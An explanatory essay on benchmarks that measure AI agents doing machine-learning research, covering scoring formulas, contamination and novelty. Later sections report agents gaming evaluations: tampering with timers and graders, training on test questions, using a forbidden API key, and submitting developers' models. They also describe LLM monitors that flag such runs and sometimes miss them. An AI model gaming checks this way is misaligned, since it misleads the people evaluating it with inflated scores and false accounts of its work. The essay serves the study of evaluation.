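# Measuring AI research capability with fixed-target benchmarks

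## What a fixed-target benchmark measures

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems. Machine-learning researchers have used benchmarks to guide their work for decades. As Hardt (2025) explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, someone splits a dataset into a training set and a test set, competitors use the training set however they like, and performance on the test set determines the ranking. For most of those decades, the competitors were people who entered models built for a single task, such as labelling photographs.

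In the last few years researchers have also begun to enter AI systems as competitors. These systems are agents, which are language models that work towards a goal in steps, running code and using tools. An agent with a research task writes training code, runs it, reads the results, changes something and tries again, often for many hours. The software around the language model, which supplies its tools, memory and instructions, is called a scaffold. Most of these tests concern machine-learning research, because its experiments run entirely on computers. Most also have a fixed target, meaning that the designers state the goal, data, permitted tools and scoring method in advance.

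*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) draws 20 tasks of this kind from published machine-learning papers. In one, the agent receives pairs of English sentences from the SICK dataset and must train a model to predict how close the sentences in each pair are in meaning. The agent has 24 hours and one high-end graphics processor (GPU). It then submits predictions for pairs whose answers it has not seen, and a script measures how well they agree with the true answers. However the agent worked, its result is a single score to compare with the best published one, 0.854.

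### The parts of a benchmark

The target states what the agent should achieve and how success is measured. Fixing it lets anyone compare two agents, or one agent before and after a change, because both are scored on the same measure. It also means the benchmark doesn't test how well an agent chooses a research question. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), one of the eight researchers interviewed described spending a good deal of time "trying to figure out what I think the important problem is". In AIRS-Bench, the problems were chosen before any agent started.

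A fixed-target benchmark gives every agent the same test, with the same data and hidden answers. It doesn't test whether an agent can decide what would count as evidence. A human researcher might well question whether SICK scores are a good measure of language understanding and collect better data, but an agent in AIRS-Bench gains nothing by raising that question.

An agent's score depends partly on its tools. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) point out that when agents search the literature with different tools, one may win only because it had access to better papers. Their benchmark, *AstaBench*, a suite of over 2,400 problems in scientific research, therefore gives every agent the same search tools and limits the results to papers from before a set date. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a collection of 140 machine-learning tasks, goes further and gives agents exactly four tools: one each for editing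 permitted parts of the code, running a test, submitting an earlier test result as final, and undoing edits. This keeps differences in tools out of the comparison, but it also leaves agents very little room to do anything the designers did not foresee.

A budget limits time, computing power, money or the number of attempts. Without one, as Bragg and colleagues note, even a crude strategy such as running a model many times and taking a majority vote can raise accuracy. The size of the budget can also change which method does best. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave an AIRS-Bench agent an adviser that picks which candidate solutions are worth running. After 24 hours, a version of the adviser that ran small pilot experiments before choosing was ahead of one that only reasoned about the candidates. But the pilots slowed it down early on, so a budget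 of a few hours would probably have reversed the order. Stopping early under a fixed budget also differs from stopping in ordinary research, because the agent has no other project to take up. Researchers drop projects that are going nowhere and start others, and knowing when to do so is a large part of the skill.

The baseline is the starting solution or score that an agent must improve on. MLS-Bench supplies complete working baselines, which makes it easy to see what the agent added. AIRS-Bench supplies no starting code, so its agents have more to do and more chances to fail. In the original AIRS-Bench experiments, only a little over half of the submissions were valid.

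The last component is the grader, the program, model or person that turns the output into a score. When the grader is a program, grading costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, grant that automatic grading makes evaluations "objective, repeatable, and cheap to scale", but object that it limits the tests to work whose success someone can reduce to a measure beforehand. An agent can improve its score by trial and error, but they do not think trial and error is enough for choosing candidate hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, or seeing that an approach has failed and starting over.

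How much of research does that leave out? Counted in hours, perhaps not a lot. Owen's interviewees described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick, while coding and debugging filled their days. Six of the eight expected that an AI able to pass engineering tests then in development would automate a substantial share of their working hours. Two were sceptical, because their own work turned on more open-ended problems. There is less conflict here than it seems. A benchmark can cover most of the hours in a research project and still miss the few decisions that determine whether the hours were well spent, and as the engineering gets cheaper those decisions make up more of what remains. (These were eight people's forecasts in 2024, so the proportions deserve little weight.)

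A benchmark with a fixed grader can also fail to measure even the narrow skill its name suggests. In DiscoveryBench, agents analyse datasets and state a hypothesis, which the grader matches against a reference. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such tests, reports that one model scored 12.1 with the data and 11.5 without it, so nearly all of its score came from the wording of the question.

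The survey sorts evaluations by the strength of the claims they can support, from surface plausibility, through correctness on a defined task, to scientific contribution. Most of the evaluations it classifies assess task correctness, and none reaches the top level. Zhang and colleagues call their levels a guide to interpretation, and no one has validated them as a scale. Still, task correctness seems the right level for a benchmark like AIRS-Bench. A high score is good evidence that the agent can do the task under the stated conditions, but any conclusion about research in general needs further argument.

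### Normalised scores

The raw scores from a suite of tasks can't be meaningfully averaged when one task measures accuracy between 0 and 1 and another measures error in its own unit. Benchmark designers therefore rescale each result between two reference points to produce a normalised score.

AIRS-Bench does this in two steps. It first converts a raw score $s$ into

$$\phi(s) = -\log_{10}\,|s - s_{\text{opt}}|$$

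where $s_{\text{opt}}$ is the best score anyone could possibly get, such as 1.0 for accuracy or 0 for an error. It then places the agent between the worst score that any tested agent got on the task and the best published one:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\phi(s_{\text{agent}}) - \phi(s_{\text{worst}})}{\phi(s_{\text{published}}) - \phi(s_{\text{worst}})}$$

The worst result gets 0, the best published result gets 1, and an agent that beats it gets more than 1. A run that fails to produce a valid answer also gets 0.

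Suppose the measure is accuracy, with an optimum of 1.0. The worst agent scored 0.5, the best published method 0.9, and the agent being evaluated 0.8. On a linear scale, the agent has covered 0.3 of the 0.4 between worst and best, so its normalised score is 0.75. On the logarithmic scale, $\phi$ is about 0.301 for the worst score, 0.699 for the agent and 1 for the published best, so the same accuracy gives a normalised score of 0.398 / 0.699, or about 0.57.

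The formula uses a logarithm to account for what Lupidi and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, call the march of nines. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the remaining errors tenfold, and so does going from 0.99 to 0.999, so the formula gives both steps equal credit. On a linear scale, the second step would count only a tenth as much as the first. The logarithm makes sense when the last few errors are hard and valuable to fix, but less so when some of the test answers are wrong, because the last few points may then be noise, which the logarithm magnifies.

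The choice can decide which agent wins. Imagine two tasks, both with the reference points above, and two agents:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Linear average | Logarithmic average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Agent B | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The steady agent scores higher than the uneven one on the linear scale but lower on the logarithmic scale. The gap between scales is also large in the real benchmark. Lupidi and colleagues report both, and the five easiest tasks (ranked separately on each scale) average 0.60 on the linear scale and 0.39 on the logarithmic one.

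The reference points are a choice, as is the curve between them. AIRS-Bench sets zero at the worst agent's score. If another agent joined the invented example and scored 0.1, the normalized score of the agent at 0.8 would rise from 0.57 to 0.68, even though its result hadn't changed. The best agent in the original AIRS-Bench paper averaged 0.40 in February 2026, and by August Foster and colleagues had reached 0.729 with a newer model. Most of that increase is presumably real improvement, but the two numbers are strictly comparable only if both teams used the same worst scores. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, instead sets zero at a baseline result and 1 at the theoretical optimum. With the published 0.9 as the baseline, the agent at 0.8 would score −1.

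A perfect result makes the logarithmic score infinite, because the distance to the optimum is zero. In *AIRA₂* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues tested an agent that beat the published best on 6 of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks. On one of them, which involves working out what a pronoun refers to, at least one run got every item right. The results table shows an infinity sign for that task, with a note that such scores are usually due to unfair solutions.

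Specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, means raising the score in a way that does not serve the task's purpose. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe cases from the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In one of its security tests, the agent was supposed to break into a server through a particular flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the logged attempts it passed by crashing the server instead. On the background page to the same work, NIST, the US standards institute that houses the center, explains that for measurement it does not matter whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. If the solution defeats what the evaluator meant to measure, the score is wrong, and it is unfair to any rival model that did the task as intended.

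### Four kinds of task

Fixed-target benchmarks differ most in what the agent must produce. The least demanding task is to reproduce a result. In CORE-Bench, for example, the agent receives a published study's code and data and must reproduce its findings. Grading is simple because the answer is already known, and success shows that the agent can carry out research that someone else designed.

AIRS-Bench is one of a larger group of benchmarks in which the agent has to improve a number. Others are built from Kaggle contests, which are public competitions to make the most accurate predictions. On these benchmarks, an agent can do better than any human has done. But the grader scores only the final number, so a deep new idea and a long search through settings earn the same credit if they reach the same number.

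Benchmark designers who want to test an agent's ideas sometimes use a rediscovery test, in which they withhold the method or conclusion of a known human result and see whether the agent can match it. Zhang and colleagues describe a FIRE-Bench problem about where in a long text a language model best uses relevant evidence. Human researchers had found that models use evidence at the beginning and end better than evidence in the middle, and the grader checks whether the agent's conclusions agree. If the test instead withholds a method that improves some measure, the grader can accept a different method that does as well.

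Any grader that matches answers against a key can mark a correct answer wrong if the key omits it. The survey gives an example from SPOT, a test in which models look for mistakes in scientific papers and the key lists errors that the papers' authors have acknowledged. Experts reviewing the models' answers confirmed a reported error in units that was missing from the key. The scoring rules count that finding as a false alarm.

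Finally, a benchmark can pose an open question, which a person still chooses but nobody has answered. For some open questions, a computer can grade the answer. It can check a mathematical proof or counterexample, for instance, even if no person could have found it. Most open questions can't be graded mechanically. If the question is why a training method works, an expert has to read and judge the agent's answer, so grading loses most of the low cost and repeatability that made fixed targets attractive.

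### New to the model and new to the world

Novelty has two meanings in this field, which people confuse. A result can be new to the model, meaning it appears in nothing the model was trained on or given, or new to the world, meaning no human had produced it before. A rediscovery test is meant to test only the weaker sense, novelty to the model, while an open mathematical problem is meant to test both.

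Researchers using older benchmarks did not have to worry about what a model had already seen. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI competitions, recounts that they trained each model from scratch on the training set and then tested it on held-out data. Language models, by contrast, are trained on much of the internet. The paper argues that tests of such models need a stricter rule, under which no test example may be too similar to any training example. Prior exposure to a task's answer, whether in training data or online during the test, is called contamination, and its effect can be large. NIST mentions that when the company Scale AI blocked models' access to a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

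Lupidi and colleagues describe AIRS-Bench as uncontaminated. They withhold the published method and its score from the agent, but both could be in the model's training data, since the papers behind the tasks are public and the SICK dataset dates from 2014. It would be safer to say that the benchmark does not give the agent the answer.

Beating the best published score also does not show that a method contains a new idea. On a second SICK task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, an agent scored 93.1%, compared with the published 90.5%. It trained two existing language models and then a simple third model to combine their outputs. Lupidi and colleagues call the solution original, and perhaps nobody had tried that exact combination on that dataset, but combining models this way is routine in Kaggle contests.

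People's impressions do not establish that a method is new either. In MLRC-Bench, which has agents tackle research competitions, ratings of how innovative a method looked had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how well it worked. Zhang and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the ratings were wrong, since a method can be original and useless. Novelty and performance need separate evidence, and showing that a method is new to the world requires a search of earlier work.

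### What people do before, during and after a run

People can contribute to an AI system's research at three stages. Before a run, they choose and frame the task. During it, they may intervene. Afterwards, they check the results and select which ones to present. In reports of AI research, "autonomous" often means only that nobody intervened during the run.

The work done before an agent starts is easy to overlook. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed the effect of some of it by giving agents the same scientific projects with less and less guidance, while keeping the goal, data and scoring the same. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the average score was 50.91 points with a full procedure, 29.10 with only the method specified, and 26.62 with no method. Nearly all of the loss came from removing the step-by-step instructions. Even with the least guidance, the agents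 still received a worthwhile goal, suitable data and a list of required outputs. Building the 60 projects took more than 31,000 hours of human work, or over 500 hours each.

A fixed-target benchmark normally allows no help during the run, which is one of its advantages over demonstrations. Some research systems are designed to accept help. For example, Agent Laboratory, one of the systems Kirgis and colleagues list, lets people give feedback between the stages of a project, so a good result is partly due to the people who gave the feedback.

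Choosing which results to report after seeing them can make a system look better than it is, even when every reported number is accurate. Kirgis and colleagues raise the case of a developer who submits many machine-written papers to conferences and announces only the acceptances. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a benchmark result is the best of several attempts. Lupidi and colleagues ran each agent at least ten times on each task. Their headline finding is that agents beat the best published result on 4 of 20 tasks, counting a task if any run did so. They also report that only about 1.6% of results beat the published best.

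## MLE-bench and RE-Bench: scoring agents against human competitors

Two benchmarks from 2024 show how agents compare with people in general, which AIRS-Bench can't do because its published best score is one number from one paper. Many later tests follow the pattern of these two benchmarks. OpenAI built MLE-bench from old Kaggle contests in which people had already competed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built RE-Bench to compare agents with human experts working under the same time limits.

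### Turning Kaggle contests into a test

Kaggle ranks the teams in each contest by how well they predict hidden test data. For *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started from 5,673 completed contests, dropped the less carefully vetted ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, on subjects from the decay of mRNA vaccines to the text of ancient scrolls. They estimate that an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to 22 of these in under two hours, excluding model training time. Another 38 would take two to ten hours, and the other 15 would take longer.

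The agent receives the contest's description and data. It must train a model and submit a file of predictions, and in the original experiments it had 24 hours and one GPU to do so. The rules forbid it from filling in predictions from its own knowledge or looking up solutions online. A checking tool reports whether the file is valid, but not how well it scores. Human competitors often had more feedback, since many Kaggle contests let teams submit up to five times a day and see a score each time.

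Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends, so Chan and colleagues rebuilt many of the test sets. They usually set aside a tenth of the public training data as a new test set and left the agent the rest. MLE-bench then compares the agent's score on the new test set with human scores on the old one, which is fair only if the two sets are about equally hard. Chan and colleagues checked that sample submissions and gold-medal submissions gave results consistent with the human leaderboard. They expect the scores to be comparable "especially on average", which implies less confidence about any single contest.

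The grader finds where the agent would have finished on the contest's final leaderboard and awards a medal by Kaggle's own thresholds:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus 1 per 500 teams |

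In a contest with 2,000 teams, an agent needs to finish in the top 200 for bronze and the top 14 for gold. In a contest with 90 teams, 36th place is enough for bronze. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. Very few people could get close to 100%. Chan and colleagues found only nine who had won medals in 75 different contests.

### What a medal shows

An agent that wins a medal has made better predictions than most of the people who entered, which takes engineering skill. The comparison is uneven in both directions, because the people often had weeks or months to work, while the agent can use models and methods that did not exist when the contest ran.

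Whether an agent wins a medal also depends on how close together the human scores are. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of ways to predict the results of machine-learning experiments, gives the example of a contest to spot cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 gets no medal. Gold medals and average percentile can also rank methods differently. Across 17 tasks in the same study, one method won gold in 11.8% of runs and another in 5.9%, but the second produced valid submissions more often and finished about ten percentile points higher on average. The study therefore bases its conclusions on average percentile.

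In MLE-bench, as in AIRS-Bench, people choose the problem, data and metric before the agent starts, a limit that Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They found that their agents did well when a well-known approach was enough, but struggled to recover from mistakes. A medal is good evidence that an agent can build a competitive model for a problem someone else has set up, but weak evidence about its ability to choose the problem and no evidence that its method is new.

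In April 2026, OpenAI nevertheless used 30 of the contests in its safety report on the GPT-5.5 model, as part of its evidence on whether AI could improve itself. The same report includes a harder test, made from 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The models had to diagnose the cause from code and logs, and the best of the three tested scored 5.8%. That test is much closer to the daily work of an AI lab, so I expect success on it to be better evidence about self-improvement than a few more medals.

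### Where MLE-bench stands in late 2026

The best agent in the original paper combined OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, a scaffold designed for Kaggle contests, and won medals in 16.9% of attempts. In November 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues reported in *Pro² Agent* medal rates of 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48 hours. The 48-hour score is the highest they know of for the full benchmark, excluding agents that used feedback from the test set. Their agent keeps a list of what may be limiting its score and possible remedies, and tests the remedies one at a time.

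No agent clearly leads at 24 hours. AIBuildAI-2, another agent in Chen and colleagues' comparison, also reached 70.7%, and *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei, reports 70.2% with a standard error of 1.2 points. Chen and colleagues ran their agent only once at each time limit, and the gain from 70.7% to 76.0% amounts to four contests. The systems also use different language models, and their computing budgets range from 12 hours on one older GPU to 24 hours on two much faster ones. For similar reasons, *Praxist* (2026), a paper on another research agent, does not compare its results with the public leaderboard. The order changes if only gold medals count. An agent called MLEvolve won gold in 34.7% of contests, compared with 24.0% for Chen and colleagues' agent in 24 hours.

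Some of the contests are also faulty. The project page for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* lists four in which the files given to the agent leak test answers. In one, the task is to predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed, and the data include a field for the username of the person who gave the pizza. OpenAI has put off the repairs until a second version because changing the contests now would invalidate existing results. Four contests account for 5.3 percentage points of the score, the same as the gain from the extra 24 hours in Chen and colleagues' experiment. OpenAI flags entries whose developers report that their agent exploited leaked test answers, including one from February 2026 that scored 77.8%.

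Contamination is harder to rule out, since winners often publish their methods. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did no better on contests it seemed to know well. Rewriting the descriptions to disguise the contests barely changed the medal rate, which was 8.5% before and 8.4% after. These checks are useful, but they were run on a 2024 model, and Chen and colleagues' agent searches the web for suitable methods before it begins. Even so, leaks on four contests can't explain a rise from 17% to 70%. Agents have become much better at this kind of work, though the ranking of the top few means little.

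### RE-Bench and equal time limits

A Kaggle leaderboard does not record how many hours a team worked. RE-Bench controls for time by giving experts and agents the same task and time limit. Its seven tasks are in research engineering, the work of building and speeding up the programs that researchers use. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025), a survey of evaluation tools, describes them as focused on reducing either a model's loss (a measure of its error) or a program's running time. One task is to write a very fast program for a GPU, and another is to build a language model from a small set of permitted operations.

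The time limit can decide whether an agent or a human expert wins. In an invented example, an agent scores 0.5 after two hours and 0.6 after eight. A human expert spends the first hour reading the code and scores 0.2 after two hours, then finds a better approach and scores 0.8 after eight. A claim that agents beat experts on such tasks therefore means little without the time limit.

Results from MLE-bench show why an agent's progress might level off like this. GPT-4o won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and the rest more slowly, so extending the time limit from 24 to 100 hours raised its medal rate only from 8.7% to 11.8%. Newer agents also get much of their score early. On the 22 easiest contests, the first complete solution from Chen and colleagues' agent won a medal 57.6% of the time, and the best of its first five won one 66.7% of the time. Human experts may also slow down,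 but what they learn about a problem in the first hours can help them later.

An agent's score also depends on how it spends its time. An agent with eight hours could work straight through or make four separate two-hour attempts and submit the best. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, o1-preview's medal rate doubled to 34.1% when it had eight attempts at each contest and a medal in any attempt counted. Each attempt had its own 24 hours, so this did not test how to divide a fixed budget. A person can't make independent attempts, because they remember the earlier ones.

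### Specification gaming on RE-Bench

In June 2025, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tried to game the scoring in 39 of 128 RE-Bench runs (about 30%), including all 21 runs of one task. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned that, and interfered with the timer. In other cases it changed how the grader compared answers, or replaced part of the grader so that every solution passed.

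One such run can badly distort an average. If an agent legitimately doubles a program's speed in nine runs, and in a tenth games the timer so that the program appears 1,000 times faster, the average speed-up is about 102, although the agent never really did better than doubling the speed. A benchmark that reports the best run would give a speed-up of 1,000. METR therefore excludes runs in which gaming produced a good score, but it warns that it may miss some. When a run mixes gaming with real improvement, someone has to separate the two. The same problem arises in the CIFAR-10 speedrun, a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible.

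METR found the first cases by looking for suspiciously high scores and reading those runs. It then read every run on the three groups of tasks where it had found gaming, and found many additional attempts that had failed. The 30% is therefore a rate of attempts, and gaming raised a smaller share of scores. High scores do not stand out on HCAST, a larger set of mostly pass-or-fail tasks, so METR used another language model as a monitor to flag suspicious runs for people to review. (Chan and colleagues also used a model to check for broken rules, as does PostTrainBench.) METR tried both methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model. Both caught the same two cases, the monitor alone caught two more, and the search for high scores alone caught one. Since each method missed cases, the true rate could be well above the reported one.

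METR found gaming in only 0.7% of HCAST runs. It suggests that gaming may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, although the RE-Bench tasks were also harder and the scaffold was different. The rates therefore apply to one model in one setting, and they would probably change if the designers hid the grader.

Misunderstanding the task does not seem to explain most of this behaviour. METR showed o3 one of the model's own plans for gaming a task and asked ten times whether the plan fitted what the user wanted. The model answered no each time. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, the instruction made almost no difference. The human experts had a financial reason to score well, but METR knows of only one who gamed a task in a similar way. However, they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR saw this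 on rare occasions.

### Looking at whole runs

Even a legitimately earned final score doesn't show how the agent reached it. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 36 long tasks, three times each, for 756 runs in total. Each task starts from working but deliberately poor code, and the grader scores the agent's result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting code and an expert's solution. In the main comparison, all the models used the same scaffold, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours.

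The models differed more in consistency than in their best work. Li and colleagues found a gap of 0.237 between the strongest and weakest models in average score, but only 0.122 when they took the best of three runs. On the GPU programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, but GPT-5.5 had the highest best-of-three score.

Li and colleagues also scored three parts of each run from its recorded results:

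- **Solution framing** measures how high the agent's best score climbs and how early, as a sign of whether it chose good directions.
- **Execution** measures how reliably the agent turns its changes into working, correct code.
- **Feedback control** measures whether it keeps its best result and recovers when a change makes things worse.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores, 0.663 and 0.652, and identical scores for framing. But GPT-5.5 was better at execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini at feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). A developer would therefore need to work on different things to improve each model, which the final scores alone would not show. Performance also varied by type of task. When agents were developing models, their code nearly always worked, but they were worst at keeping their gains.

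The framing score is calculated from results, which makes it repeatable but means it can't fully separate the quality of an idea from the skill of carrying it out. A good idea with a bug in it counts as poor framing until the agent fixes the bug.

Li and colleagues had language models judge the novelty of 252 solutions, the best from each model on each task. Only three qualified as novel approaches. Most of the strongest solutions adapted or combined known techniques, and Li and colleagues conclude that the agents work more like engineering optimisers than independent researchers. That seems a fair description of the agents' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence about their ability, because each task offered a reliable way to score well with known methods and no extra credit for a new one. A sensible human engineer might have made the same choice.

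## PostTrainBench: what the rules allow and how they are enforced

A language model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. Given a multiple-choice question, it may keep writing without picking an answer. Developers make it useful through post-training, which is further training aimed at particular tasks. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training without help.

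Each run pairs one of four small base models (models without post-training) with one of seven tests. The tests cover competition mathematics (AIME 2025), school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval), creative writing, health advice, and function calling (BFCL), which means turning a request into an exact command for another program. The agent has ten hours on one H100 data-centre GPU and must submit a model that scores as high as possible on the test. It gets unrestricted internet access and a script for running the test any number of times, but no starter code or training data.

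The agent is given no training data, so much of its task is finding or writing some. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 collected about 203,000 programming examples to prepare a model for HumanEval and filtered out any that matched the test. Training on them timed out 38% of the way through, with under four hours left, so the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples and started again. The model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37.3%.

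The internet also holds the test questions, their answers, and the developers' own post-trained versions of the same base models. The two main rules are therefore that an agent may not train on the test's questions or answers, and may not submit or build on any model except the base model it was given. After the run, a judge model (an agent running on GPT-5.1 Codex) reads the code and decides whether the agent broke each rule. Under its instructions, agents may look at the test questions, but unclear cases of overlap count as breaches. A run with a breach gets the base model's score.

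### Scores against the base models and the developers

The overall score is a weighted average over the seven tests. Each test's weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{s_{\text{official}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

where $s_{\text{official}}$ is the average score of the developers' versions and $s_{\text{base}}$ that of the base models. Closing the whole gap on any one test therefore adds the same amount to the total, about 6.2 points.

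| | Overall | BFCL | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 | 1.7 | 22.6 | 5.1 |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 23.2 | 75.9 | 25.5 | 5.0 |
| Developers' versions | 51.1 | 85.0 | 36.2 | 29.2 |

The best agent's tripling of the base models' score is less impressive than it sounds. By the formula, over a third of its 15.7-point gain came from function calling. Another quarter came from GPQA, where it only reached 25%, the score expected from random guessing. The base models had scored below chance because they often failed to answer in the required format, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt fixes much of that without training. Rank and colleagues therefore expect agents to reach about 30 fairly easily, but think that getting past 50 would take harder techniques. Nearly all the agents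 relied on supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training on example answers. None of this required a new post-training method, which is what InnovationEval tests.

Newer agents have gone well beyond the easy gains. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper on a post-training agent, reports results separately for several base models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised one of them from 4.5 to 36.5, while the developer's version scored 44.8. That closes 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version, whereas Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four base models. The comparison is rough, since one base model may be easier to improve than the other three. The largest part of the remaining gap is in creative writing, where the agent's model scored 13.6 and the developer's 49.2, followed by competition mathematics (15.0 against 26.7).

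### Why a narrow win is possible

Even the early agents sometimes beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scores 67%. An agent also trained SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for the official version, even though Hugging Face had trained that version for tool use. The agents had ten GPU-hours, while official post-training takes thousands.

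Google needed one model that could chat, reason, write code, work in many languages and behave safely. Improving one of these abilities can weaken another, so its developers had to compromise. The agent's model, by contrast, is tested only on BFCL, and it loses no points if ten hours of training on function-calling examples have ruined its ability to hold a conversation. PostTrainBench does not run the BFCL model on the other six tests, so it doesn't measure how much the model's other abilities declined.

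Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, says on its *PostTrainBench* page that the combined score reflects broad post-training competence. That is reasonable if it means that the agent can handle seven kinds of task. But the agent does this by making seven specialised models from each base model, which a developer can't ship as one assistant.

In October 2026, *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version of the task closer to the developers' problem. Agents had to train one model for six of the seven tests at once, though six tests still cover far less than people ask of an assistant. The strongest existing agent method averaged 15.4 with the smallest base model and 40.8 with a larger one. These averages use a different formula from PostTrainBench's, and different language models ran the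 agents.

### Breaches, and the rules that followed

Rank and colleagues rewrote the prompt and added the judge after early trials with a simpler prompt, in which an OpenAI agent edited the scoring code to inflate its result and Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Agents also need an OpenAI API key, because an OpenAI model grades the writing and health tests, but they could use it to have a stronger model write their training data. A rule in the scoring script now forbids this. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the ban two and a half hours into one run, then used the key anyway after hours of failed training. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

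Despite the rules, the judge flagged 23 cases of contamination among the newer agents. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of them in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 GPQA questions, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the aim was to overfit. In a less obvious case, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names. When its own training kept failing, Kimi K2.5 broke the other prohibition by submitting the developer's finished model.

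Other cases show how hard the rule is to write. The public BFCL dataset has a section labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it, apparently by mistake. Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had got wrong and wrote new examples aimed at those failures, which falls somewhere between reading the test and training on it. Gemini 3 Pro relabelled its model as a different type so that the scoring script would format the questions in a way that suited the model. This involves neither test data nor a substitute model, so the judge's two questions don't cover it.

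Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such loopholes, citing Opus 4.6 as an example. The pattern is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second and had no flags. Rank and colleagues also accept that the judge may miss violations or flag runs that broke no rules. METR's monitor for RE-Bench missed cases too.

The penalty is mild, because a run caught breaking the rules still gets the base model's score. Suppose that a base model scores 10, honest training would bring it to 30, and training on the test would bring it to 90. Cheating then gives a higher score on average unless the judge catches at least three quarters of breaches. An agent whose honest attempts have all failed loses nothing by cheating, even if it is caught. The prompt doesn't mention the judge or the penalty, so neither could have deterred any agent. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues,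 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, has an equivalent penalty. A run whose submission contains a deliberate cheat scores zero, which is also the score of the starting solution.

PostTrainBench's written prohibitions seem to change what agents do. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark's HumanEval task with Claude-based agents and found no cheating in four runs under the original rules. When they deleted the four rules against specific cheats, agents cheated in four runs out of five, and one model reached 99.4%. The runs were few and their time limits varied, but the difference is large. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary by thinkingaides, is right to call the penalty an after-the-fact correction. But given these results, it goes too far in arguing that agents have no meaningful reason to distinguish improving the model from gaming the test.

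### BaitBench: planting the shortcut

In PostTrainBench, the judge has to determine afterward whether an agent cheated. Prasad and colleagues built BaitBench so that they would know the shortcut in advance. Its tasks use artificial tables of numbers. The agent sees training data and a public test set, and tries to get the best score on the public set. A hidden test set without the shortcut shows whether the improvement was real.

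In one task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the agent must predict

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the row's 50 features, $\beta$ is a fixed set of weights and $b_e$ is an offset specific to entity $e$. The features account for about 40% of the variation in $y$, the offset for another 40%, and noise for the rest. The features say nothing about the offset. But the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can average an entity's training values and capture both parts. The hidden set contains only new entities, for which there is nothing to average.

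A second task has test rows that nearly duplicate training rows and have the same answers, so an agent could copy the answers from the training data. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should find that it can't beat 50% accuracy.

Across seven agents and 1,258 runs, the two judge models classified an average of 57.1% of submissions as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often did no experiments, to 76.1% for Opus 4.6. By task, it was 82.5% on the entity task, 72.5% on the duplicates and 16.3% on the coin flips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had a clean record on PostTrainBench, took shortcuts in 62.2% of runs.

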